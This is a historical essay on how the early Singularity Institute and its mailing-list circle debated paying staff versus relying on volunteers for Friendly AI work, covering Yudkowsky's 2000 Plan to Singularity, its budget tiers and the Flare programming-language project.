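# Paid Staff or Volunteers for Friendly AI in the Early Singularity Movement

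## The people, the mailing lists and the question of pay

The early Singularity movement was a loose circle of programmers and writers who set out in the late 1990s to bring about an artificial intelligence more capable than any human. They knew one another mostly through e-mail. In July 2000 three of them founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It was among the first organisations to treat the safety of such an AI as a research problem. It also had to decide early on whether to pay people for the work or rely on volunteers in their spare time.

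These people used "Singularity" to mean the creation, through technology, of intelligence greater than human. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had spread the idea with a 1993 essay. The argument is that a mind that can improve its own tools of thought will use the better tools to make the next improvement sooner. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Gordon Worley gave the example of an AI that designs a chip twice as fast as the one it runs on, moves to the new chip, and designs the next doubling in half the time. If the first design takes time T, the whole series takes T + T/2 + T/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2T however many doublings there are. Worley admitted that the real thing would not be so simple. The sum holds only if each new chip needs no more thought than the last and if manufacturing keeps pace, for which he counted on nanotechnology.

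A "seed AI" was the proposed way to start the loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was twenty at the time, described it in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), a long strategy document that he posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000. A seed AI begins below human level but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. The closest thing to one that Yudkowsky could cite was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals are benevolent towards humans and stay benevolent as it rewrites itself. Keeping the goals benevolent is the harder part, since a program that can change its own design may also change its goals.

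### Three mailing lists

The oldest of the lists belonged to the Extropy Institute, a nonprofit for transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to get past the biological limits of human life. The Extropians list began as a benefit of membership. In a message that Yudkowsky (1999) quoted and answered in *Re: Nextropians*, Harvey Newstrom remembered a time when only paying members could read it and nobody kept an archive. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, the archive of the original list holds about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years, or roughly 45 messages a day. The author count leaves out people who only read the list. Members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

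Most of the talk was speculative. For two weeks in September, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's Singularity on the list, with Vinge taking part, and argued among other things about whether humans could understand posthumans at all. In the same month, a subscriber who signed himself den Otter made a more practical proposal, which reappears in *Singularity mailing list* (den Otter, 1998). He wanted to watch the key technologies and acquire wealth "by any effective means" to set up a research facility for superintelligence. Mitchell Porter replied that he had just created a new mailing list through a web service. Setting up a list took a few minutes, but a research facility needed money that few of the people talking seemed to have.

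Yudkowsky started a list of his own the following spring. Announcing it, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, repeated three complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor posts, and nobody in the conversation with the resources to do anything. Singularitarians, meaning people who work to bring the Singularity about, would pool their time, brains, influence and money. He approved every subscriber himself. He thought the movement "rather oversupplied with brains relative to money", and so he was ready to admit any millionaire with a passing interest while holding everyone else to strict standards of reasoning, manners and spelling. (He set the launch for 11 April 1999. The charter has 11 March, evidently a slip, which at least one later chronology has copied.)

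In *Singularitarians policy*, written four days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1999) answered a question about whether the list was only for the rich. He wrote that it was also for volunteers, writers, students and researchers, provided that people whose time was valuable could bear to read it. The sample messages in his charter give some idea of the help he expected. In one, a person has 100 megabytes of web space to spare, and in another, someone needs a volunteer to program an online poll.

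The SL4 list followed in February 2000. Its name, short for "Shock Level Four", comes from Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate comfortably. One participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians list so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. The biggest of these was artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do the whole range of human tasks. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and moderators enforced this.

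The lists overlapped considerably, and the Extropy Institute lent its server for SL4's first live chat. As late as November 2000, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, described the Extropians list as a major rendezvous for futurists and protested that vetting newcomers would kill it. He had vetted every member of his own list the year before, presumably because he thought a meeting place had to be open to newcomers in a way that a working group did not. No subscriber count has surfaced for either of his lists, but the people who ran the SL4 chat room told visitors to expect a dozen or more others there at any hour, which would fit an active core in the dozens.

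Unsurprisingly, the movement got writers first. Its members were scattered and short of money, and a person working alone at a home computer in the evening can produce mostly text. They also found one another through text. Yudkowsky guessed, from experience with one of his websites, that it took at least a thousand actual readers to produce one person who would help, or perhaps a hundred if the readers were already used to futurist ideas. On those figures, essays and web pages were how the movement recruited, and he thought writing had about the lowest barrier to entry of any volunteer work. Worley said openly that he hoped somebody would read his FAQ and go on to help code the seed AI.

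### From speed to safety

In January 2000, the plan was to develop AI before nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Yudkowsky regarded AI as the best route to the Singularity and nanotechnology as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, since a war fought with it might leave nobody alive. He wanted AI by 2010, and by 2005 if possible, but offered these dates as deadlines rather than forecasts.

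On this view, AI was the means of rescue, and the danger was delay or interference. Yudkowsky described a "nightmare scenario" in which a seed AI is ready to run and the Institute's board of directors loses its nerve or starts demanding "unworkable Asimov Laws", named after the rules for robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. He wrote that leaving the seed AI's design alone was one of the risks a mature leadership had to take.

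Yudkowsky changed his mind between 2000 and 2003, according to the online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, when he realised that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His first long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI*, reached version 1.0 in June 2001. In 2004 he wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on how an AI's goals might be tied to human values. By 2005, when the Institute moved from Georgia to the San Francisco Bay Area, the risks of AI had become its main subject.

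Worley wrote his FAQ some time after SL4 began, and his views fell somewhere in the middle of this change. He thought there was a high chance of the Singularity going wrong and that Friendly AI was the best protection. But he rejected any delay because he expected the Singularity to save millions of lives.

This matters for the argument about pay because the job was changing. In a race, extra help is nearly always welcome, and a bad contribution wastes only the time it takes to discard it. Who works on the design matters much more if a mistake in an AI's goals might be fatal and permanent. People discussing volunteers in 2000 and in 2004 could therefore use the same words for quite different work.

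### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Atkins, then Sabine Stoeckel, though accounts differ on the day. The Atkinses supplied the early funding. The Institute stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on its Form 990, the annual public tax return for American nonprofits, and according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* it kept that wording through 2006. Nonprofits fill in the form after the year it covers, so the word "Friendly" is weak evidence of what the founders had in mind that summer. Other accounts describe the original aim simply as speeding up the development of AI.

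The Institute began to accept donations in April 2001, after it became a 501(c)(3) public charity. This status let American donors deduct their gifts from taxable income and opened the way to grants from private foundations, which seldom fund anything except public charities. In an announcement preserved on the Foresight Institute's page *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the Institute was analysing seed AI and Friendly AI and starting to press the case for Friendly AI on other AI projects. In the long run, it intended to design, build and teach the seed AI that would become the first AI beyond human level. These plans required research, advocacy and engineering, and someone good at one would not necessarily be good at the others.

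### Membership nonprofits and open source

The founders had two existing models to draw on. The closer one was the membership nonprofit, such as the Extropy Institute or the Foresight Institute, which promoted and studied nanotechnology and counted Yudkowsky among its Senior Associates. The many members of such an organisation contribute mainly by paying a modest fee, which helps to support a newsletter, meetings and perhaps an office, and can also be used to employ a few people. Yudkowsky took his sense of scale from Foresight, which spent $404,000 in 1997 and listed eleven staff in 1999. Because these figures come from different years, they are a poor guide to what any one person earned.

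He did not want to copy it. He argued that a formal membership combines a list of supporters, a newsletter subscription and a source of funds, which work better separately. The fee keeps people out, and no reasonable fee could pay for an attempt to change the world. Even institutions that ask the public for small donations, he noted, typically get 80% of their funding from a few large donors. He partly granted that it is fair for members to pay when the aim is just to support a newsletter for them.

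Open-source software was organised in nearly the opposite way. The famous examples were the Linux operating system, the Apache web server and the programming languages Perl and Python. Anyone may read the source code, and users who find a fault or want a feature can write the change themselves and submit it to an open forum. Unpaid contributors did much of the work on the product itself. By 2000 companies had grown up around Linux, so paid and unpaid labour were already not clearly separated. Eric S. Raymond, a programmer whose essays were the movement's guide to the subject, held that a project gets more contributors when it puts fewer obstacles in their way.

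Yudkowsky expected each good idea in an open AI project to attract more programmers, whereas in a closed project it would only add to the workload. He thought ten full-time developers in a company would probably do worse than one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers.

He saw that the comparison had a weak point, since Linux contributors were mostly people who wanted to use Linux and a half-built AI has no users. He expected volunteers to join out of excitement once the program had done something impressive. He thought they would then need about another year to produce a version fit for businesses, and only then could he hope for developers who also used the software. He planned to make the early versions useful as programming tools so that an industry would form around them. The plan did not last long after the Institute was founded. By September 2000 he had marked large parts of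 the document obsolete, and the Institute now intended to have a private team design the seed AI. He attributed the change not to safety but to a better understanding of seed AI, which might let a project succeed with fewer resources.

### Four questions in one

The two models combine paid and volunteer work in different ways. Whether a project uses volunteers is therefore a separate question from who does its core research, which here means designing the AI and its goals. Unpaid people could work on the core of Linux, while a membership nonprofit may leave its central work to staff, and its members may never see it.

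Supporting work, such as keeping the website running, drafting grant proposals and answering newcomers' questions, is different because a person can do most of it in a few hours a week without understanding how a mind works. For his first stage of funding, Yudkowsky imagined full-time developers at the centre, with volunteers or other institutions providing services such as technical support. It is consistent to want volunteers for the mailing list and salaries for the programmers.

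Even volunteers need someone to support them. A programmer who volunteers in the evenings lives on his wages from a day job, and a student may live on money from his parents. An organisation can draw on membership fees, foundation grants or one rich donor, and each source comes with its own conditions. Foundations usually pay for a particular project, as Yudkowsky observed, while an individual donor is more likely to let the organisation spend the money where it is most needed.

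Someone also has to judge who is good enough to do the work. Yudkowsky warned believers that being a Singularitarian "doesn't mean you're any good as a coder", and he wanted arguments over a feature settled in favour of whoever was right, believer or not. A salary gives an organisation more applicants to choose from, but it does not help anyone recognise a person able to design a safe mind, and neither does an applicant's willingness to work for nothing.

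## The case for paying people in The Plan to Singularity, 2000

Yudkowsky had been asking who would pay for the Singularity for at least three years before he published *The Plan to Singularity*. In *Plan in Advance*, Yudkowsky (1996) told the Extropians list that any serious effort should be funded by venture capital, or by one rich backer if the work was too slow or too dangerous for investors. Someone had suggested raising funds at Star Trek conventions, but he thought that any source other than these two risked turning the effort into a cult. He wanted the other subscribers to prepare complete plans for every level of funding from $100,000 to $10 billion, and to keep up-to-date lists of the relevant researchers and their salaries. He told people not to volunteer to him, because he did not think he could run such a project.

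In March 1999, Yudkowsky told the list that he was designing his AI "unpaid, whenever I can spare an hour". An hour later he asked for money. *NOW* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a foundation that would start with a few million dollars. It would hire him, perhaps a few other competent people, and someone to ask Silicon Valley tycoons for more money. It would also run an open-source website to recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The programmers would presumably be unpaid, so the proposal already combined a few paid staff with many volunteers.

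The replies were about how to get the money. One subscriber, answering Yudkowsky the same evening, advised him to prove himself as a software designer first. The subscriber argued that nobody lets an architect build a skyscraper as his first commission, and that the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Douglas Lenat had both used the reputation from small successes to win larger projects. Billy Brown, replying to Yudkowsky the next morning, expected funding to be hard to find and suggested earning some by selling code generators, programs that write other programs. In *Project list?*, den Otter (1999) considered money the key to everything else. He did not mind where it came from, and asked whether anyone knew how to set up a phone-sex line. Lyle Burkhead, who had invited business ideas almost three years earlier and got no response, concluded that Extropianism was not about making money. Yudkowsky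 agreed, but said that being a Singularitarian was about money for the time being, because the movement had less of it than of time or brains.

These people doubted whether anyone would pay a nineteen-year-old who had not yet made his name as a programmer, but none of them argued that the work should be unpaid. When Yudkowsky launched his own list that April, he promised posts on the commercial potential of AI and a few business ideas. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the list's members first heard of the Plan on 17 September 1999, under the title "Creating the Singularity".

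Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced the finished document to the Extropians on New Year's Day. It was 403 kilobytes long, with only five kilobytes on volunteers and 28 on what to do if nanotechnology comes first. The rest of his thinking about pay is spread across the chapters on programming, fundraising and getting started, and some of it supports a different conclusion from the section on volunteers.

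### A job like any other

In the section "Volunteers: Good or bad?", Yudkowsky traced the customs of charity to people's wish to ease their consciences. In his account, rich people give money and sit on the board, middle-class people give time, and the paid staff get less than full moral credit because they are paid, even if they passed up better salaries. His caricature was a tobacco executive who makes up for the job by working as a clerk in the "Hungry Cat Drive". He named nobody who defended these customs, and seems to have been arguing against a general attitude rather than anyone in the movement.

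He rejected this attitude, holding that trying to create the Singularity is as valid a job as running a factory. He argued that factories keep humanity alive for another day, but a species that only survives from day to day will eventually run out of luck, so somebody has to be trying to win. He compared the work to that of an ambassador trying to prevent a particular war, which nobody expects the ambassador to do in their spare time.

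Yudkowsky supported the comparison with rough economics. Suppose technology allows 90 million people to support 100 million, where it used to take all 100 million. Everyone can become richer, or the spare 10 million can lose their jobs and starve. They can also work on a common project such as space travel or AI, or the economy can absorb them in paperwork. He thought America mostly chose paperwork, and he preferred a mix of higher living standards and common projects. At most, this shows that a rich society can afford to pay people to build an AI, not that AI is the best use of them or that any particular person has a reason to fund the work. Yudkowsky granted the last point, saying that the Institute might be a framework for humanity's quest without humanity putting any money in.

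He also wrote that "sacrifice is unnecessary to validate altruism". One could reply that sacrifice is still useful evidence of motive, since someone who gives up a salary for a cause is probably not there for the money. Yudkowsky did want the leading programmers to be believers who would not lose their nerve when the time came to run the AI. But he proposed to attract them by mentioning the ideals in the project's literature, and hoped that those who cared enough to work full-time would do so because they knew what was at stake.

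The practical argument for paying people is that asking volunteers for difficult sacrifices "burns" willpower and commitment to make up for missing money. Yudkowsky wrote that this could work, because the cause was important enough to many of them, but that it should be a last resort. He considered conserving willpower and commitment the policy's direct usefulness to the Singularity, and thought the speech about real jobs and real altruism probably belonged among the things to tell funders and supporters. The practical argument doesn't depend on that speech, since a person who thinks unpaid work is nobler than paid work may still not want to exhaust the most dedicated people in the first two years.

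He made exceptions for people with enough money in the bank to do whatever they wanted all day and for people who gave small amounts of time. He said the Institute should pay everyone else if it could afford to, and that full-time contributors would then be staff rather than volunteers.

This rule depends on how much time a person gives, not on what they do with it. Under the rule, someone who answers newcomers' e-mails for forty hours a week should be paid, but someone who spends an hour a week improving the AI's design need not be. Yudkowsky did not say when a small gift of time becomes a large sacrifice, so it is unclear whether a student who contributes twenty hours a week and fails an exam should be paid.

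### Solid and shoestring operations

Yudkowsky returned to willpower in a later section on building a solid operation. An operation is solid if its resources match the problems it is likely to face. In a shoestring operation, people rely on willpower to make up for missing resources, and extraordinary effort becomes routine.

To make the difference more exact, he imagined a bell curve of a person's effort, from "hardly trying" at one end to "supreme effort" at the other. Work at the midpoint takes some willpower, but no more than the mind naturally replenishes. A plan that assumes 50% output is therefore solid, one that assumes 90% is a shoestring, and one that assumes 100% is unworkable. He did not measure anything, and the percentages are slightly ambiguous, because the midpoint of a bell curve is the level a person exceeds half the time, which is not necessarily half of the person's maximum.

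The reasoning holds if we treat the figures loosely as shares of possible output. People who normally work at 50% can double their output when something goes wrong, while those already at 90% can add only a ninth and are more likely to cause the problem themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that shoestring operations have "a nasty habit of burning people out, especially programmers". He wanted to save extraordinary effort for problems that nobody had foreseen.

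Yudkowsky admitted to some prejudice on the subject. He disliked the romance of the company in the garage and the idea that only people who work sixteen hours a day are worthy to save the world. He was more impressed by someone who plans well enough not to need such days. In March 2000 he made a related point about business, writing that many of the most creative people, perhaps most of them, lack the energy for sixteen-hour days, so a system that funds only those who can work them will lose a lot of good ideas.

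Planning for half effort seems odd if, as Yudkowsky thought, a nanotechnological war might come as early as 2005. The best answer is probably that even on his hopeful schedule the work would take five to ten years. That is too long for anyone to work at full intensity, and a programmer who gives up in the second year contributes nothing after that. He did let the plan depend on extraordinary brilliance, because he saw no way to build a mind without it.

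By this definition, a volunteer project need not be a shoestring operation. A hundred people who each give two easy hours a week are working well below their limits, and losing one of them barely affects the others. Yet Yudkowsky, in his chapter on getting started, called "the volunteer strategy" a shoestring operation and complained that it involved little effort, had little prospect of rapid growth and offered no means of coping with growth if it came. He was therefore making two criticisms of unpaid work, that projects relying on heroic effort wear people out and that casual ones may never get anywhere.

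### A paid core and a thousand volunteers

The plan depended heavily on volunteers. It had two open-source programming projects. Aicore was to be the core architecture of the AI, and Flare was a new programming language in which to write it. Yudkowsky wanted to put the first resources into Flare because it was easier to build and explain, and because an organisation that hoped to grow needed an early success.

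Yudkowsky knew that an open-source project can run without paid staff at its centre. Linux had begun in a Finnish student's spare time, and large projects had run with no full-time developers. But he thought this arrangement was fragile, because the whole project then depends on what happens in the leader's life. Flare and Aicore were new ideas rather than improvements on existing tools, so newcomers had less to build on. He therefore wanted the few key people to work full-time, with a support operation that could grow with the project. He expected no lasting harm if the project grew faster than the Institute.

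He also favored salaries because most volunteers would join only once there was a working program, so somebody had to write the first version before they came. He guessed that Flare would take six months to a year to reach a public release, and that Aicore would need two to three years before it did anything impressive. Part-time volunteers could do the early work, but he expected a full-time team in one place to be considerably faster. Later, he hoped for a good deal of unpaid help, especially with the modules that would give the AI its abilities in particular fields. On this schedule, the project would most need money for salaries at the start, before most volunteers had joined and when it had little to show donors.

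Yudkowsky also discussed one disadvantage of a paid centre. A student who runs a project in his spare time knows that he has no authority over the people who donate their work, and this keeps him polite. A salaried leader at an institute might forget that he has no such authority. Yudkowsky thought that a few people with enough self-awareness, which he believed comes from studying evolutionary psychology, could keep their egos out of the way. He called this "not too much" to ask, but it is a fairly demanding requirement for staff.

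He had also changed his mind about venture capital since 1996. He now argued that founding a company would take too much time and had a 90% chance of failure. By the time the founders were rich enough to start on the real project, the planet would "probably have fried". An investor would want attractive products rather than a mind, and would probably insist on keeping the architecture proprietary. The Institute would then lose its volunteers, the loss he was warning about when he compared ten full-time developers with one developer with a thousand volunteers. Supporting companies that sold technical help for Flare could still operate alongside the nonprofit and make some Singularitarians rich.

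His comparison holds easily on hours alone. If a full-time developer works 40 hours a week, ten of them work 400, so the single developer needs another 360 from the thousand volunteers, or about 22 minutes a week from each. This figure does not include the time needed to check a thousand people's contributions or explain the project to them.

The weak part is the number of volunteers. When he wrote, Yudkowsky knew of "at least three potential part-time volunteers". He guessed that one reader in a thousand would help, so finding a thousand volunteers would take a million readers, or a hundred thousand who were already used to futurist ideas. A working program would probably recruit programmers more efficiently than an essay. But in January 2000 there was no working program, and both the ten developers and the thousand volunteers in the comparison were hypothetical.

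Yudkowsky also wanted volunteers to help raise the money for paid staff. The rich people he hoped to reach did not welcome approaches from strangers, so they would have to read about the Singularity and get in touch themselves. Somebody had to write what they would read, and he had been creating websites as a volunteer for three years. He also liked the idea of "open-source grant proposals", in which volunteers would draft applications to foundations from a shared stock of material. He was not sure this was feasible, and thought grant writing might turn out to be a full-time job.

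### What it would cost

Yudkowsky worked out what the project could do at several levels of funding, from none to more than anyone on the mailing lists had, rather than treating salaries as all or nothing. He gave the larger sums only as orders of magnitude and acknowledged that they were rough.

| Money available | What he expected it to allow |
|---|---|
| $0 | Very slow development by part-time volunteers |
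| About $30,000 | A launch in the hope of attracting more money, with a return to part-time work if none came |
| About $100,000 to start, with $300,000 available | One developer on Flare and one on Aicore, for at least three years |
| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, a paid evangelist to recruit users and volunteers, and central offices |
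| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Research on the seed AI without limits on speed, supercomputer time and publicity on a large scale |

If the $300,000 was the whole cost of three years, it came to $100,000 a year, or $50,000 for each of the two developers, including all other expenses. He meant this as a cautious figure, enough to see the project through rather than "launching it into the air and praying", which more or less described the $30,000 version. He would have economised further by starting with Flare alone, or with one developer. He was also prepared to start with compromises such as lower salaries and underpowered equipment, which he wanted to fix as soon as more money came.

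Yudkowsky checked his estimate for the second stage, $100,000 to $1 million, against the Foresight Institute's 1997 spending of $404,000. That figure falls within the range, but the range is so wide that this is a weak check. He complained that real figures on nonprofits' running costs were "amazingly difficult" to find online, and asked readers to correct him.

The stage below all of these was a skeleton institute, with legal status and a board but no money coming in or going out. He estimated that the legal work could cost $1,000 to $12,000, though another section allowed up to $15,000. The institute would allow foundations to make grants to it and give donors somewhere to send a cheque. The stages did not have to come in order. He said that if Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Netscape, offered ten million dollars, they should set up a ten-million-dollar institute as fast as they could.

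In this plan, money mainly bought speed. Yudkowsky thought that a couple of dozen staff could probably reach the Singularity if they had unlimited time. His fear of nanotechnology convinced him that they did not, and his case for the larger budgets depends on that fear. A reader who thought the danger remote could accept nearly everything he wrote about salaries and still see no need for a hundred million dollars.

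The source of the money mattered nearly as much as the amount. Foundations mostly pay for particular projects, and Yudkowsky worried about how far the Institute might change its work to suit them. If nobody would fund Aicore, for example, it could offer to build an AI that taught children mathematics. He would have liked such a teacher for its own sake, but kept the idea as a last resort because it would divert research talent and delay the first release. Rich individuals were likely to attach fewer conditions, and he saw no way to reach the last stage without them. His main strategy was to find at least one donor so wealthy that "we simply don't have to worry".

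Paying the people who designed the AI would also limit their control of the Institute. As Yudkowsky understood the law, employees could make up at most 49% of a California nonprofit's board, so the designers could not hold a majority if they were paid. He could think of two Singularitarians he wanted on the board, himself included, and both would probably be on the payroll. The Institute would then need at least three directors who were not. Yudkowsky feared a nervous board most of all, so he planned staff contracts that would let the engineers quit together and take the code elsewhere. The Institute would also publish its accounts, including everyone's salary, so that a successor could copy it.

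### Whether to wait for the money

Near the end of his argument for solid operations, Yudkowsky wrote that he might be "making the wrong tradeoff", because a donor rich enough to fund the project properly might be so hard to find that waiting for one was riskier than going ahead with very little money. If the project could find only inadequate funding, it would have to get by on that during the early stages.

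Relying on a donor is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's position. He preferred to save on effort because planners decide how much effort a plan demands, but they have no such control over whether a donor appears. He conceded that finding a funder was one of the improbable events he had to assume. Volunteers tend to tire one at a time, while a plan that depends on a single rich donor either has the money or does not.

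Whether a group should let volunteers start now or hold out for salaries depends partly on its chance of finding the money. The numbers of people in this example come from the Plan, but the hours are invented for illustration. Three volunteers working 10 hours a week each give 30 hours in total, and two full-time staff working 40 hours each give 80. Suppose that a group that holds out and finds no money ends up with neither staff nor volunteers. If the chance of finding the money is p, holding out gives an average of 80p hours a week, ignoring the time spent searching. That is more than 30 only if p is above 30/80, or 37.5%. A twenty-year-old asking strangers to fund such an ambitious project should probably not count on a chance that high.

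Yudkowsky wrote, however, that work "could revert to part-time status" if a launch failed to attract money. If p is the chance of finding money, the group then averages 80p + 30(1 − p), or 30 + 50p, hours a week after the search, which is more than 30 for any chance above zero. It loses only the work that people would have done while they were looking. Suppose the group plans for three years and its volunteers spend the first six months only looking for money. Two and a half years at 30 + 50p hours a week must then exceed three years at 30, which requires a chance above 12%. If the search takes only 10 of their 30 weekly hours, they lose 260 hours in the half-year. Success would add 50 hours a week for the remaining 130 weeks, or 6,500 hours, so a 4% chance is enough.

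These thresholds would fall further if, as Yudkowsky believed, an hour from a full-time programmer is worth more than an hour from a tired one in the evening. They would rise if a failed attempt did lasting damage. Someone who left a job to join a $30,000 launch may not be able to go back to volunteering when the money runs out, and the three volunteers may have lost interest by then. Delaying the launch is a good bet if the volunteers keep working in the meantime and a poor one if they leave, so keeping them is very important, even though Yudkowsky wanted to pay everyone who did serious work.

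Yudkowsky also didn't want to settle for a minimal budget because he thought that planning to be poor could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. He had a point, at least about paperwork, since a few friends with a mailing list cannot apply for a foundation grant. The skeleton institute looks like the soundest of his proposals because setting up the nonprofit costs only a few thousand dollars and does not commit anyone to waiting.

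### The reception

John Grigg praised the Plan on the Extropians list within three days, calling it a magnum opus and hoping people would support it. His only comment on the substance was a joke that taking control might upset the powers that be. Yudkowsky thanked him, corrected a slip in the passage Grigg had quoted, and reported that the document had already reached version 1.0.2, but neither of them mentioned salaries.

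Grigg's is the only known direct reply to the Plan, and one friendly message is not much evidence of what people thought. It does fit with the March 1999 exchange, in which subscribers questioned whether the money would come, not whether Yudkowsky should have it. All of these messages are from the Extropians list. Yudkowsky also posted the Plan to the Singularitarian list and a transhumanist one, where readers may have answered differently, and SL4 did not open until five weeks later. Still, the movement does not seem to have been divided between supporters of volunteers and supporters of paid staff. Few people around Yudkowsky seem to have opposed paying staff, though nobody had yet provided the money.

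In January 2001 Yudkowsky said he had stopped thinking of the seed AI as a job for the whole human race because he had worked out how to build it himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. Samantha Atkins, who was not one of the Institute's founders, asked him where the plans for development, funding and staff were. She wrote that she had heard extravagant claims and not much of substance. Yudkowsky replied that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it, not that he had obtained funding or hired a group of highly intelligent engineers, all of which took time. The Institute was then almost six months old and did not accept donations until April.

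## What volunteers did and what was kept for a hired team, 2000 to 2005

When Samantha Atkins asked in January 2001 where the plans for funding and staff were, Yudkowsky had already withdrawn most of his existing plan. In a notice he added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the Institute's founding, he gave up open-source development for the time being and wrote that an AI industry might prove unnecessary. Under the revised plan, a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages.

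This was a large change, because he had argued in the body of the same document that a mind is too complex for any one project with a realistic budget.

His one reason was a lower estimate of the resources needed, for which he referred readers to the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his technical account of the design. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he had rushed out a first draft of that version in May 2000 and published a revision in September, within a week of declaring the Plan obsolete. The old strategy would still be "a valid fallback plan" if the problem proved harder than he expected.

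The reasoning works if open source is mainly a way to get enough labour, since a project that needs less labour can do without it. But Yudkowsky had also argued in the Plan that outside users think of better designs and contribute "intelligence as well as labor". A project that needs fewer programmers may still need as many good ideas, and he did not explain in the notice how a private team would replace the ideas it lost. He also did not mention salaries. "Private" described who could see and change the design, so a private team could in principle consist of volunteers.

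### When safety became a reason

Safety is the obvious reason to keep strangers away from the design of a dangerous machine, but Yudkowsky did not mention it in the notice. He last modified the surviving copy of the Plan on 25 April 2001, a week after releasing the first draft of *Creating Friendly AI*. It would have been easy to add a sentence about safety then, if he had thought of it as a reason for the change. (He may only have been regenerating the file, so this is modest evidence.)

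*Creating Friendly AI* did contain material for such an argument. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, posted on a blog under the title *Yudkowsky* (2005), one of the work's main points is that an AI would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers had painstakingly put in. It would not be arrogant or competitive by nature, but it would not feel empathy either. If so, nobody can count on the AI's good nature to make up for something the programmers forgot, and a careless contributor to its goals can do far more harm than a careless contributor to a web server.

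Emerson (2004) set out the Institute's safety policy in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, of 18 May 2004. The Institute would not begin any project with a major potential for existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival, until it had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. The theory of Friendly AI therefore had to be complete enough before programming could begin. This policy did not settle who should do the work, but a group that has to prove its design safe before running it needs people who can follow the proof, and in the same bulletin Emerson asked for "the very best we can find".

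This was a much stronger reason to be selective than the one in the notice, but the decision to use a private team had come almost four years earlier.

### Flare

Three months after Yudkowsky's last edit to the Plan, the Institute started an open-source project after all, to develop Flare, the programming language he had wanted to build first. On 16 July 2001, in *PROJ: Flare*, Yudkowsky posted links to quickly written notes so that programmers could decide whether they were interested, "and if so, how interested". The formal launch came a week later. Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *Fwd: flare announcement* that the Institute's board had chosen Dmitriy Myshkin to lead the project.

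Programmers write most languages as plain text, which other software has to decode before it can work with the program. But Lisp, long popular with AI researchers, represents both programs and data as lists, so one Lisp program can easily analyse another. Flare was to represent programs, data and ideally the state of a running program in XML, a format that puts every item inside labelled tags, which can contain further tags. The Singularity Institute (2001) called Flare the first "annotative" language, because a programmer could attach new information to an item without disturbing what was already there.

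Suppose a line of code sets a speed limit of 50. One annotation could record that the unit is miles per hour, and another that the line had failed a test the day before. A tool that recognised neither annotation would still read the number 50. A seed AI has to examine and rewrite its own code, and labelled parts should be easier for it to work with than raw text. The Institute also hoped Flare would spare its researchers from having to become compiler experts. It did not expect the language to supply any of the intelligence, and said it would write the prototype AI in Python if Flare was not ready in time.

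Samantha Atkins had already said XML was a bad choice. When the notes came out, she repeated that it was a markup language for moving data between systems, and said she could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to write and maintain something as sophisticated as a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered the next morning that programmers' only other options were plain text and Lisp, and the project went ahead with XML.

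Flare could attract people whom an unfinished AI could not, because a programming language can be useful to people with no interest in AI. The Institute welcomed those who joined "solely because you love annotative programming", and hoped they would also get a warm feeling from helping the Singularity along. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001), a news item on a futurist website, presented the language as useful for AI research "among other uses". The licence was open source and adapted from Python's.

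The Institute thus let anyone work on the tools but reserved the AI itself for a private team. This division was less clear than it looks, because the AI was supposed to alter its own source code through Flare, so a fault in the language might have become a fault in the AI. Nobody seems to have raised this problem in 2001, and it would have mattered only if both Flare and the AI had become usable.

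Myshkin answered only to the board, so Yudkowsky had no formal authority to give him orders, even though Yudkowsky was writing the specifications. Yudkowsky had earlier worried about salaried leaders who try to give volunteers orders, and that may be part of why someone else was put in charge of Flare.

The Flare Project listed five people on its home page: Myshkin as project manager, Yudkowsky for specifications and architecture, Mike Li as senior architect, and Michael Baj and Richard Walker as software engineers. A company called ePoet had donated the project's domain name, which the Institute acquired in December 2001, so the page must date from at least five months after the launch. Five people is a respectable team for a new language, though far fewer than the thousand volunteers Yudkowsky had once imagined.

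There is no sign that the Institute paid any of them for work on Flare. When Myshkin accepted the post, he looked forward to working with "programmers and volunteers", by which he probably meant people who write code and people who help in other ways, rather than paid and unpaid people. The 2005 Wikipedia article describes Tyler Emerson, who became executive director in March 2004, as the Institute's second full-time employee. If that count is right and Yudkowsky was the first, Myshkin and the other three were never full-time staff, though they could have been paid for part-time work.

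The Flare project did not get very far. In the summer of 2001 the Institute was still working on the design and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. After the project got its domain name, the home page still described a "current proposed design" with "proposed features". None of the accounts mentions a usable release, though Yudkowsky had once expected one within a year.

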